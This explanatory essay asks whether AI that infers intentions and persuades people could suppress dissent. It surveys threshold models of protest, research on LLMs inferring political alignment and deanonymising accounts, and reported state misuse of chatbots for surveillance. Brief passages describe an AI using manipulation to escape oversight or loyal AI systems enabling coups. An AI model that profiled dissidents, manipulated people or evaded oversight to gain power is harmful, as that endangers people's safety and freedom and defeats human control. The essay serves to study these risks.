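# Could AI that infers intentions and persuades people suppress dissent, and how would that be measured?

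## What the claim says, and what counts as suppressing dissent

Governments have long tried to find out who opposes them, and to change those people's minds or keep them quiet. This used to take many informers, censors and propagandists. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over much of the work, because a language model can read more text than any police force, estimate what the writers think, and talk with millions of people at once. Whether that would weaken opposition across a whole population depends on how people decide to speak up or stay silent, how well AI systems can infer what someone thinks, and how much they can change people's opinions or actions.

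The strongest recent statement of the worry is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He writes that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, read the world's electronic communications and make sense of them. A government could then use it to list everyone who disagrees with official policy, "even if such disagreement isn't explicit in anything they say or do", and crush pockets of disloyalty while they are still small. Amodei also thinks that models that were part of people's daily lives for months or years, and learned to predict them, could persuade many of them, perhaps most, to adopt any ideology the operator chose. A leader could use such models to "suppress dissent" even under repression that would drive most populations to revolt.

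He also sees this danger in democracies. He notes that the US government could probably record everything people say to each other on street corners without violating the Constitution, and that AI could use the recordings to infer the loyalties of many or most citizens.

Amodei's claims are conditional on AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and run as millions of copies. He says that nothing in the essay should convey "certainty or even likelihood". His evidence on influence is thin. He points to "AI psychosis" (delusions that grow in long conversations with a chatbot) and to people who have relationships with AI girlfriends. These cases suggest that a chatbot can strongly influence some users, but they don't show that an operator could choose the direction of that influence or extend it to a whole country.

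Readers also disagreed about his motives. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) called the essay thorough, while critics cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. The critics may be right, but the company's motives don't affect whether the mechanism would work. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) dispute the mechanism itself, arguing that AI repression has inherent weaknesses.

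### Dissent and its suppression

Dissent is disagreement with those in power. A person can keep it private or express it in public. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports that a pensioner called Yuri received three years of restricted freedom after writing "No to War" in marker on buildings in the Russian city of Astrakhan. People can also act together in a march or a strike, or organise in parties, unions or exile networks that outlast any single march.

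These forms of dissent can change in different directions. Private disagreement can grow while public disagreement disappears if enough people profess views they do not hold, which is called preference falsification. A lack of public protest is therefore weak evidence of what a population thinks. Many people also join a protest only once a certain number of others have joined (their participation threshold), so when a few people stay away, many others may too.

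Suppression means reducing the expression or organisation of dissent without addressing the grievance behind it or giving people good reasons to change their minds. This includes scaring people into silence, even if their private opinions don't change. It also includes dishonestly persuading people to drop their complaints, since they will protest less without having been given a good reason to.

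*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) draws on political science to define three related terms. "Anticipatory repression" is pre-emptive coercion, intimidation and harassment to maintain control. "Information control" is the monopolising and manipulating of information channels, and includes surveillance. "Coercive capacity" is the extent to which the executive monopolises force. These terms describe what governments do or possess, whereas suppression, as defined above, is a result. A government may harass people for years and still face louder opposition at the end. Sania and colleagues compared six deployed systems, including licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies, so the definition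 of suppression should not depend on the type of regime.

### Reading minds, watching people

Mental-state inference means estimating a person's beliefs, attitudes or intentions from data about them. Watching behaviour is older and simpler. The Russian authorities identified Yuri from surveillance footage, and they didn't have to infer his view of the war because he had written it on a wall.

Much of the AI-assisted surveillance that has come to light is closer to watching people than to inferring their intentions. The rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) summarised one operation that Anthropic had found on its own platform, in which suspected Chinese state-linked operators used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners. The operators gathered birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts, which is clerical work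 that AI speeds up. This can do a great deal of harm, but it involves collecting facts about people rather than estimating their beliefs.

A network aligned with an Iranian opposition group came closer to inference. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the network's members scraped more than 500 social media channels, sorted people inside Iran by traits including political alignment and arrest history, and analysed roughly 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. A user model is the picture an AI system builds of a particular person and uses to predict or respond to them.

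Amodei's wording goes further than any of this. The sensible interpretation is that the disagreement is not "explicit" because the person never states it, but her friends, what she reads and how she phrases things give some clue to it. If nothing she said or did showed it, a model would have nothing to infer it from. Even when a model can infer that she disagrees, that doesn't show she intends to act. Many people who dislike a government have no plan to do anything about it, so a list of them is a poor guide to who will join a protest.

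### Persuasion, manipulation and force

Persuasion is changing a person's attitudes or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if these hold up when the listener examines them. They treat deception, which is deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

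Other definitions put more weight on concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as covertly subverting their decision-making. The difference matters for ordinary propaganda. A broadcast that openly plays on fear of foreigners conceals very little, but it works by bypassing people's judgement, so it is manipulation under the definition given above. Some cases will be disputed whichever test is used. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* acknowledges that current frameworks do not reliably separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

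Coercion can leave people's beliefs unchanged but make acting on them riskier. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which is about AI agents influencing one another, describes coercion as threatening and imposing negative consequences, a description that also fits a police summons. Censorship keeps a view from reaching its audience. In practice, a government will mix all of these methods. *Inter-Agent Influence* points out that a threat may work better when it comes with a justification that helps the target rationalise giving in.

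### Four cases that test the definition

If a government reads its citizens' complaints, learns that a district has no clean water and repairs the pipes before anyone marches, protest falls because there is less reason for it. That is roughly what people want from a government, and it isn't suppression. But the same system can also be used to suppress dissent. In November 2026 Iran launched an AI platform that maps neighbourhood resources and influential local figures, which officials present as a way to find out what people need. It runs through mosques and the Basij, a paramilitary force responsible for domestic security. *Iran's new AI surveillance network raises fears of crackdown* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), an article openly hostile to the Iranian government, relays experts' warnings that the authorities could use the platform to find opponents. We can't tell from the software alone which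 purpose it serves, so we have to look at what happens to the grievance. The answer may be mixed: if officials repair the pipes but arrest the woman who organised the petition, the arrest is still suppression even though the repair is good government.

Suppose people plan to protest a new tax because they believe it will fall on the poor, and they drop the plan after a chatbot shows them that it won't. Nobody has suppressed their dissent, because they changed their minds for good reasons. But if a government floods every phone with accurate points in its own favour and blocks the replies, the blocking is censorship, and people who never got to hear the other side have not really weighed the matter. An opinion poll can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because it will show the same shift whether the chatbot reasoned with people or tricked them. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure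 of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy for a similar reason, since the changes may come from both fair and unfair techniques.

People may also fall silent because they wrongly believe that a machine is reading them. No such machine exists, or it exists and works badly, but they delete their posts and stay at home. Expression has fallen, the grievance stands, and no one has given them a reason to think differently. That is suppression. The general name is a chilling effect: people hold back lawful speech or action because they believe they are watched and may be punished. Global Voices makes the related argument that a state has less need to display force once citizens know that it can identify them afterwards from recordings. In that argument the belief is true, but it would do the same work if it were false. So a government might get much of the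 benefit of mental-state inference from a press conference. (Whether anyone intended the silence is a separate matter, and bears on blame more than on the effect.)

The hardest case is one in which protest continues but no longer matters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to fire, officials to process paperwork, and workers to produce what the state taxes. Each group can refuse, which has been a crucial check on rulers. If AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could do all three jobs, strikes would stop nothing and the ruler would not need soldiers who might mutiny. Amodei makes a similar argument about the economy. He says that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population, and that this bargain may fail when the need disappears.

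Lost leverage is not suppression under the definition above, because people still speak and organise, even if the ruler can safely ignore them. It seems better to keep this definition than to broaden it, because lost leverage and suppression have different remedies, and a researcher who counted demonstrations would find no change. The two are still connected, since people who come to think protest is futile may give it up. Forethought observes that coups often succeed by creating an impression of inevitable success, which discourages opposition. A ruler with automated police also has less to fear from ordering a crackdown. But a ruler who no longer needs the population has less reason to care about its opinions, so lost leverage might partly replace suppression.

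Forethought says its scenario requires AI far more capable than today's, installed in armies and ministries. Some sources of leverage over the ruler that do not depend on labour would remain, such as foreign pressure or a split among the ruler's allies, though Forethought expects that loyal AI systems could eventually replace the allies too.

### Who could hold the ability, and who has used it

Amodei ranks the possible holders by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines advanced AI, autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Then come democracies with strong AI industries, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies, presumably including his own. A company acting alone would have to rely mostly on influence, because it has the models and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users,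 but no power to arrest them. A state may have to get its models from somebody else, but it can also use its police and courts to frighten people.

An AI system might also act on aims of its own. Amodei rejects the view that this is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he takes the risk seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that manipulative content could help such a system escape oversight. Opposition to the system would count as dissent only once it held power over people, and manipulation before then would be a means of gaining that power.

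Being able to suppress dissent with AI, trying to do so and succeeding are different things, and the public record is mostly about attempts. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that people linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran used Claude to streamline surveillance. In Mali, a single consultant to the security authorities built the system. HRIC adds that actors linked to Chinese security organs targeted organisers of Tiananmen Square commemorations. These are clear attempts to suppress dissent, but evidence that organisers were targeted does not show that fewer people attended the commemorations.

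The influence operations also show attempts to shape opinion without confirmed effects. Anthropic removed three Iranian state-aligned accounts that planned campaigns to shape opinion at home and abroad. It found some of their material on a domestic messaging platform but did not show that the material changed anyone's mind. In Kenya, a batch of fake grassroots posts praising a minister never spread beyond a circle of fake accounts and local influencers. Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the Iranian opposition network's posts drew. These cases support only limited conclusions, because Anthropic sees what happens on its own service, it selected the cases for being notable, and an effect that nobody could confirm may still have occurred.

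Experiments suggest the same gap between trying to manipulate people and succeeding. In a study of 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques (its propensity) did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy).

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that AI could suppress dissent by reading and persuading people comes down to five premises.

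1. AI can infer dissenting intentions. From data about a person, it can estimate whether she disagrees with those in power and means to act on it, even when she has not said so.
2. It can do so usefully across a population. The resulting list contains enough real dissenters, and few enough other people, for somebody to act on it.
3. Being read deters people. Those who believe that a system can work out their views say less in public and join fewer protests.
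4. AI can change what people do, and not only the answers they give in a survey straight after a conversation.
5. These effects reach enough people, last long enough and add up, so that dissent falls across the population.

AI could suppress dissent by several routes, and each depends on a different set of premises. A government could frighten its citizens with a system that does not work, which requires deterrence but no ability to infer intentions. A company could talk its users out of protesting, which requires influence but not fear. A government could also arrest the right fifty organisers, which requires accurate inference. It would need a police force willing to make the arrests too, a condition that is assumed but is not on the list of premises. Proof that AI cannot read intentions would therefore rule out only this last route. All three routes require that effects on individuals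 add up, and this premise is the hardest to test because almost every experiment on persuasion studies people one at a time.

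## How individual choices add up to protest or silence

If something makes each person in a city slightly less willing to march, the next march may shrink slightly, collapse or stay the same size. The outcome depends on how people react to one another, because most look at what others are doing before they take a risk.

### The threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied yes-or-no choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people make them. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before she thinks the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. The same reasoning applies to strikes. A teacher without tenure has more to lose from being one of a few strikers, so she will wait for more colleagues to commit.

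In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, nobody would follow the instigator, and the riot would end with one rioter. The two crowds differ only in that one person is slightly more cautious, but Granovetter suggests that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

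In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). For example, if 60% have joined, the share taking part at the next step is the share of people whose threshold is 60% or lower. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r, because the current turnout is then too small to bring in anyone new.

A row of thresholds from 0 to 99 is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average threshold of 25. He kept the average fixed and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around it. As the spread grows, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Granovetter saw no obvious sociological reason for the jump, which comes entirely from the shape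 of the curve. A pollster who measured only the average willingness to riot would find no difference between a crowd just below that point and a crowd just above it. In *Threshold Models Revised*, Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in collective action to its distribution.

Chance can have an equally large effect. Suppose thresholds across a city are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of these crowds would contain no instigator, and another 14% would contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half the crowds would therefore produce one rioter or none, even though thresholds across the city stay the same. A quiet week after a government switches on a new surveillance system may also be due to chance.

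### Hidden opinions and sudden revolutions

Granovetter takes people's preferences as given, and in his basic model everyone can see who has joined. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, considered what happens when people conceal their preferences. Those who come to dislike their government tend to hide it for as long as the opposition seems weak. This preference falsification reinforces itself, because each person who keeps quiet makes the opposition look weaker to everyone else. A government can then appear secure until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly bigger and the government's support collapses.

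In Granovetter's crowd, a small change in one person might be enough to start an uprising. In the version that ends with one rioter, two people have a threshold of 2. Suppose a policeman insults one of them and her threshold falls to 1. Nobody notices the change, but the next time the instigator breaks a window, all 100 people riot. Observers would look for a cause large enough to explain the uprising and would not find one.

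Kuran applied the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). The revolutions of 1989 surprised both leaders and participants. He argues that East Europeans hid how much they despised their governments, which misled everyone, themselves included, about whether an uprising could succeed and gave those governments an "aura of invincibility".

In this account, rulers know as little about private opinion as their subjects do, and mental-state inference might help them most by filling that gap. A government that could estimate private opinion would see opposition growing while citizens still saw no sign of it. It could then make concessions or arrests before dissenters discovered how many others agreed with them. The estimates would also be a liability, because dissenters would learn how much support they had if the estimates leaked.

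People can also learn from a protest. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1994), examines 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. Lohmann interprets them as an informational cascade, in which people infer something hidden from what others do in public and then act on it. In her account, the demonstrations made public some of what people had known only privately about the regime, and the regime was then no longer viable. The demonstrations slowly died out because they had little left to reveal.

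A large crowd can therefore attract people for two reasons. In Granovetter's riot it makes joining safer, while in Leipzig it also gave people at home evidence that things were as bad as they suspected. On this reasoning, it matters who marches as well as how many. Everyone expects committed radicals to turn out, so onlookers learn less from seeing them than from seeing shopkeepers and parents march. A censor who blocks pictures of shopkeepers and parents marching withholds that evidence, even if he cannot stop anyone from marching. The end of the Leipzig demonstrations also shows that turnout can fall because a protest has achieved its aims rather than because it was suppressed.

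The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp objected that Lohmann's model makes unrealistic assumptions and lacks empirical input. He prefers surveys from 1990, which suggest that East German protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime. This is a problem for any account in which people learn accurately from turnout. But the respondents already knew the outcome, which may have affected their memories.

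### Three ways to quiet a crowd

A government that wants silence could make everyone slightly more cautious, stop a few people who would join early, or hide how many others have joined. Granovetter's formula can be used to compare the effects of these methods on two crowds. The first has 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, just past the point where the number of rioters in his model jumps to nearly 100. The second is more willing, with an average of 15 and a standard deviation of 10. The figures below are the final numbers of participants, calculated from Granovetter's formula but not reported by him.

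| Change | Crowd near the tipping point | More willing crowd |
|---|---|---|
| None | nearly 100 | nearly 100 |
| Everyone's threshold rises by 2 people | about 4 | nearly 100 |
| The 2 readiest people never join | about 2 | 98 |
| People see only 4 in 5 of those taking part | about 6 | nearly 100 |

Each of these small changes ends the protest when the crowd is near the tipping point, but makes little difference in the more willing crowd. They would also do little to a crowd that was already quiet, because almost nobody would be left to deter.

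The two methods have similar results but require different abilities. To make everyone more cautious, a government has to reach many people, which it might do through a chatbot with millions of users or a widely feared surveillance system, but it doesn't need to know anything about any particular person. To stop the early joiners, it has to find them, and they may be rare and hard to tell apart from people who merely complain. If it arrested two people at random from the crowd near the tipping point, the other 98 would still protest. Targeting the most cautious people would achieve just as little. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the government could persuade the fifty most cautious never to join and still face fifty rioters.

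Hiding turnout requires control over what people see, and it doesn't change their opinions or their courage. Granovetter describes a related case, using the sociologist Robert Merton's term "pluralistic ignorance". People who have already made a choice keep it private because they fear being known as one of a few. Others don't act because they don't know that the number of people who have made that choice has already passed their thresholds.

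This also works in reverse. If outrage at an arrest lowered everyone's threshold by two, a handful of protesters could grow into a mass protest. Granovetter notes that when police arrive in force, taking part becomes riskier, but it may also become more attractive to people with a particular ideology.

### Networks and targeted arrests

So far everyone in the crowd has paid equal attention to everyone else. Granovetter also considered what happens when people give a friend twice the weight of a stranger. A man with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 of 100 people rioting would normally stay out. But if he knows 20 people in the crowd and 15 of them have joined, the crowd looks to him like 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. Friendship can also stop a riot. One of Granovetter's collaborators simulated friendships in the crowd where all 100 people had rioted when everyone counted equally,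 and the most common result was a single rioter.

Siegel's *When Does Repression Work?* uses a network model to explain why empirical studies disagree about whether repression reduces collective action. People in the model differ in their interests and social influence. The structure of their network strongly affects how much repression reduces participation and how much an angry backlash increases it.

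The choice of whom to target matters most where many people take their cue from a few. Suppose twenty villagers each decide whether to march by watching the priest. If the police arrest him the night before, nobody marches, but if they arrest one of the villagers, the other nineteen still follow him. In another village, each person watches several neighbours and will march if any of them does. A single arrest achieves little there, because almost everyone has someone else to follow, and the police would have to frighten the whole village. Targeting can also backfire badly in places like the first village, if the priest's arrest makes his parishioners angry enough to march without him.

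A government with good data on who influences whom could tell these villages apart. The Iranian platform that maps influential local figures would gather some of this data, whatever its official purpose. But researchers have not settled which features of a network matter. Siegel's *Social Networks and Collective Action* concludes that the effects of a network's size, weak ties and elites depend on how the network is arranged and on what motivates its members. In the simulations in *Social Networks, Protest, and Repression*, mass mobilisation did not depend on how dense or clustered the first protesters' network was. Both results come from models, and Siegel asks for more empirical work on network structure.

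### When people stay home because others go

In the threshold model, a larger crowd makes people more willing to join. Economists call such choices strategic complements. If a larger crowd makes people less willing to join, perhaps because they think the march will succeed without them, their choices are strategic substitutes.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested which description fitted students in Hong Kong before the march of 1 July 2016, a yearly protest against authoritarian rule. A week before the march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and paid them a little for accurately guessing how many other students in the study planned to go. The true figure was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure and reminded them of their own guesses. Two weeks after the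 march, they asked everyone whether they had taken part. In all, 1,234 students completed the three surveys.

The same message raised expected turnout among students who had guessed too low and lowered it among those who had guessed too high. In both groups, students were less likely to march when they expected a bigger protest. Among the 873 who had guessed too low, those who received the message expected turnout among their fellow students to be about 4.5 percentage points higher than the comparison group did, and 1.4% of them marched, compared with 3.5% of the comparison group. Among the 361 who had guessed too high, the message lowered expected turnout by about 9.5 points, and 7.3% of those who received it marched, compared with 0.9% of the comparison group.

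The result is impressive because the message didn't urge anyone to do anything, but it rests on only 37 marchers. Among students who had guessed too low, 8 of the 585 who received the figure marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who didn't receive it. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who received it marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who didn't. Cantoni and colleagues compared the result with 10,000 random reassignments of the students, which supported their original statistical tests, although the drop among the low guessers was only weakly significant.

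They also had to rely on the students' own reports of whether they had marched. A separate test suggested that the students answered honestly about sensitive political opinions, except that many concealed their support for violence. The march was peaceful and no arrests followed, so the students seem unlikely to have lied about marching.

Cantoni and colleagues offer three explanations, with suggestive evidence for each. One more marcher adds little once a march is big enough to matter. The students also believed that a bigger march was more likely to succeed but more likely to provoke a crackdown. And someone who wants to show her friends that she is committed to the cause shows it better by joining a small march than a large one.

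They expect protest decisions to be substitutes mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest, as Hong Kong's did in 2016. Complements are more likely in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail, and also where all protest is illegal and a crackdown is certain whatever the turnout, because a larger crowd there mainly spreads the risk. Even at the march they studied, the effect might have reversed at a different level of turnout.

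This distinction determines whether people's responses to one another weaken or amplify the effect of pressure on individuals. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 points, though they warn against reading the number too literally. Suppose that a threat directly keeps 10% of a population at home, and that everyone expects the drop. If people respond as the students did, others partly replace those who stay home, and turnout falls by about 6.5 points. If each point of expected turnout instead raised people's chance of marching by half a point, turnout would fall by 20 points, double the direct effect. By this reasoning, the effect of AI-assisted intimidation would be amplified most in harshly repressive states, while in a freer society it might be partly offset.

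It also changes what a government would want to hide. Some of the Hong Kong students joined the march because they learned that fewer others were planning to go than they had thought, so a censor who made the march look small might have increased turnout.

In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) used indirect incentives to bring randomly chosen Hong Kong students to one protest. Attending made them more likely to join a protest a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. Keeping people away from one protest might therefore make them less likely to attend a later one, even if their views stay the same, but the experiment only tested getting people to attend.

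### Can anyone measure a threshold?

The main objection to threshold models is that nobody can observe a person's threshold before they act. Researchers can infer it afterwards from when the person joined, but Granovetter concedes that this is a tautology that explains little. Choosing thresholds after the event also lets researchers fit the model to almost any outcome. A person's threshold depends on the situation, so it can differ from one riot to the next and may change during a riot if the police arrive. Some people have more than one threshold. A cautious man might join when half the crowd has joined and leave when 90% have, because he fears that so large a riot will bring reprisals.

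Granovetter reports that David Dozier tried to do better using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier worked out how thresholds varied with the women's characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted the outcome in the other five. His predictions were worse than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, and many of these were almost exactly right. Granovetter urges caution because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the adoptions he used them to predict. Contraception is also much safer than protest in most places, so people have less reason to hide how they would decide.

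A government would face the same difficulty. Even an AI system that estimated thresholds quite accurately could misjudge a crowd near its tipping point, where being off by one on a single person's threshold can mean predicting one rioter instead of a hundred. Its errors would matter much less in a population far from tipping.

The rest of the argument holds without exact thresholds, as long as people differ in how many others they want with them before they act, and act partly on what they expect others to do. The Hong Kong experiment is evidence for the second point, even though the students responded in the opposite direction to Granovetter's rioters. Granovetter says the model is no longer interesting where most people would either act alone or never act, whatever others did. Outside such cases, the average change in individuals doesn't determine the change in turnout. If a study found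 that talking to a chatbot made people two percentage points less willing to protest, a march might lose a few people or nearly all of them. To find out which, researchers would also have to measure what people expect others to do, and whether expecting others to protest makes them more or less likely to join.

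## What AI can infer about a person's views and intentions

To stop people from starting a protest, a government first has to identify them, which is harder the less they have revealed. If a woman posts that the president should resign, a program only has to read the post. Working out her politics from her posts about gardening takes more inference, and predicting what she will do next month takes more still. Inferring her current thoughts when she has said nothing would come closest to what most people mean by mind reading.

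### Clues in ordinary writing

Much of the recent research builds on *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested how well nine language models could infer the age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income of 520 Reddit users from their comments. People often reveal these things without noticing. In one example, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where these turns are common.

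GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It was most accurate about sex (97.8%) and least about income (62.5%). Using commercial software to strip out place names, dates and similar details gave limited protection, since GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

"Right" here means that GPT-4 agreed with labels the researchers assigned by hand after reading the profiles, without checking them with the Reddit users. The researchers dropped any label they were not at least "quite certain" of, which removed some of the hardest cases. The finding matters mostly because they estimate that a model can do the job at a hundredth of the cost and in a 240th of the time that human readers need. None of the eight facts was political, though, so the study does not show that a model can pick out a government's opponents.

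*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, could infer which party people favoured from what they wrote online. The models also had to rate their confidence in each answer. Some of the writing came from Debate.org, a site where people argued about anything from taxes to music, and covered 3,511 users who had described themselves as Republicans or Democrats. The rest came from Reddit, where users don't state a party. The researchers therefore chose about 1,000 people whose comments were well received in a conservative forum and about 1,000 whose comments were well received in a Democratic one, then collected what they had written elsewhere on the site.

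The researchers scored the answers with F1, averaged over the two parties. F1 combines precision (the share of people labelled Republican who are Republican) with recall (the share of Republicans the model labels correctly). A coin toss would score about 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. GPT-4o's scores were as follows.

| What GPT-4o had to go on | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on a non-political topic | 0.62 | 0.61 |
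| A person's non-political texts combined | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A person's political texts combined | 0.75 | 0.83 |

From a single non-political text, the model does only a little better than chance. It does better when it can use many texts by the same person and rely on the few predictions with the highest confidence. Ordinary machine-learning classifiers trained on labelled examples reached at best 0.61 on single Debate.org texts and 0.58 on single Reddit texts. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on both (0.65 and 0.62 across all topics) without that training, so someone with no labelled data could do the same.

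Among the "non-political" topics, debates about religion revealed almost as much as debates about politics (0.74), while sport, music and fashion revealed less. The texts in which GPT-4o was most confident often contained words such as "abortion" or "tax", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", which have become signs of party loyalty in the United States. Lee and colleagues repeated the test after removing anything that looked like hidden political content, and the models still performed well.

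Everyone in this study supported one of two parties, in nearly equal numbers, so the model never had to identify people who didn't care about politics. Real opponents of a government may be far rarer, which would make a list of them much less reliable. The Reddit users were also keen enough to win approval in partisan forums. In a country where people can lose their jobs for their opinions, they have good reason to keep signs of those opinions out of their writing. Lee and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other languages and political systems.

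### What adverts give away

Advertising systems adjust what they show to each user, so the adverts people see can reveal something about them even if they never post anything. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tried to infer people's traits from these adverts. A browser plugin recorded 435,314 adverts that 891 Australian volunteers saw on Facebook between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model described each advert, guessed the person's traits from each browsing session and wrote a short explanation of its guess. It then combined the explanations into a profile, which the researchers checked against the volunteers' questionnaire answers.

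The model got gender right 76% of the time, and its guesses about age were off by less than one age bracket on average. It chose the right party preference from five options (Labor, the Liberal–National Coalition, the Greens, none and other) 41.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that guesses based on national figures did much worse. Always guessing the Coalition, the most common answer nationally, was right 3% of the time because hardly any of the volunteers supported it.

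But 37% of the volunteers preferred Labor, so a program that answered "Labor" for everybody would have scored 37%. Two years of adverts improved on that by less than five percentage points. This is a demanding comparison, because an outsider might not know that the volunteers leaned towards Labor, but it is the right one for judging how much the adverts revealed. The model did tell the smaller groups apart better than an "always Labor" rule could, so the adverts do carry a little political information.

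A stronger model didn't help. On a sample of 100 browsing sessions, GPT-5 identified the party correctly 25% of the time and GPT-4o 26%, while six human judges averaged 25%. The best of the six models reached 32%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that better AI won't necessarily infer much more when the data contain little information about someone's politics.

### Putting a name to an account

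Knowing that an anonymous account belongs to a dissident is of little use to the police until they know who runs it. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) points out that matching anonymous records to people used to take expertise, custom engineering and a lot of labour, and that language models can partly remove these obstacles.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent could identify people from their online posts. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of each person's posts. The agent identified 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

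They also built a system that doesn't depend on web search. It summarises what an account reveals, searches a database for similar profiles, has a model compare the best candidates, and names one only if its confidence is high enough. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, it looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the matches, while an older method found 0.1%.

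Success in matching a person's posts depends heavily on what that person writes. The researchers split Reddit users' movie discussions into two halves and used the system to match them. With 90% of its matches correct, it found only 8.5% of the pairs. It found 3% of users who mentioned a single film in both halves, and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more. A dissident who posts rarely and keeps to one subject would be much harder to find than a talkative one.

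Lermen and colleagues say their Hacker News test probably overstates success, because people who link to their LinkedIn page weren't trying to hide their identity. The Anthropic Interviewer data, a set of partly redacted interviews about how people use AI, allow a more realistic test. Lermen and colleagues picked 33 scientists from the set who had described their past research, and their agent seems to have identified nine of them. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the participants in all 1,250 interviews, including those with workers and artists, and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since there is no list of correct answers to check the other matches against.

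To get round that problem, Wen and Li made up 822 interviews from the public web pages of real people, so they knew who each one described. The best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Some models identified 15% to 28% even without web search, because their training data included information about them. The 48% rate is so much higher than 3.4% because the made-up interviews describe people who have websites and have answered questions about themselves in public. The method therefore threatens an exiled journalist more than a factory worker with no public profile.

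Wen and Li also told the models to protect people's privacy. Accuracy fell from 75% to 22% on the cases they tested. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it while searching, so anyone who controls the system could read it in the search records.

Companies that run chatbots have a further advantage, because they hold their users' earlier conversations. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a company could recognise a known user who had switched to an anonymous service. Among about 30 programmers using coding assistants, the researchers could link at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of them. Among ordinary chatbot users they managed this for at most about 10%, at a setting that also wrongly matched up to 10% of people who weren't in the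 company's records. That is better than chance, since the program has to pick one name out of hundreds, but it would be too unreliable to justify an arrest.

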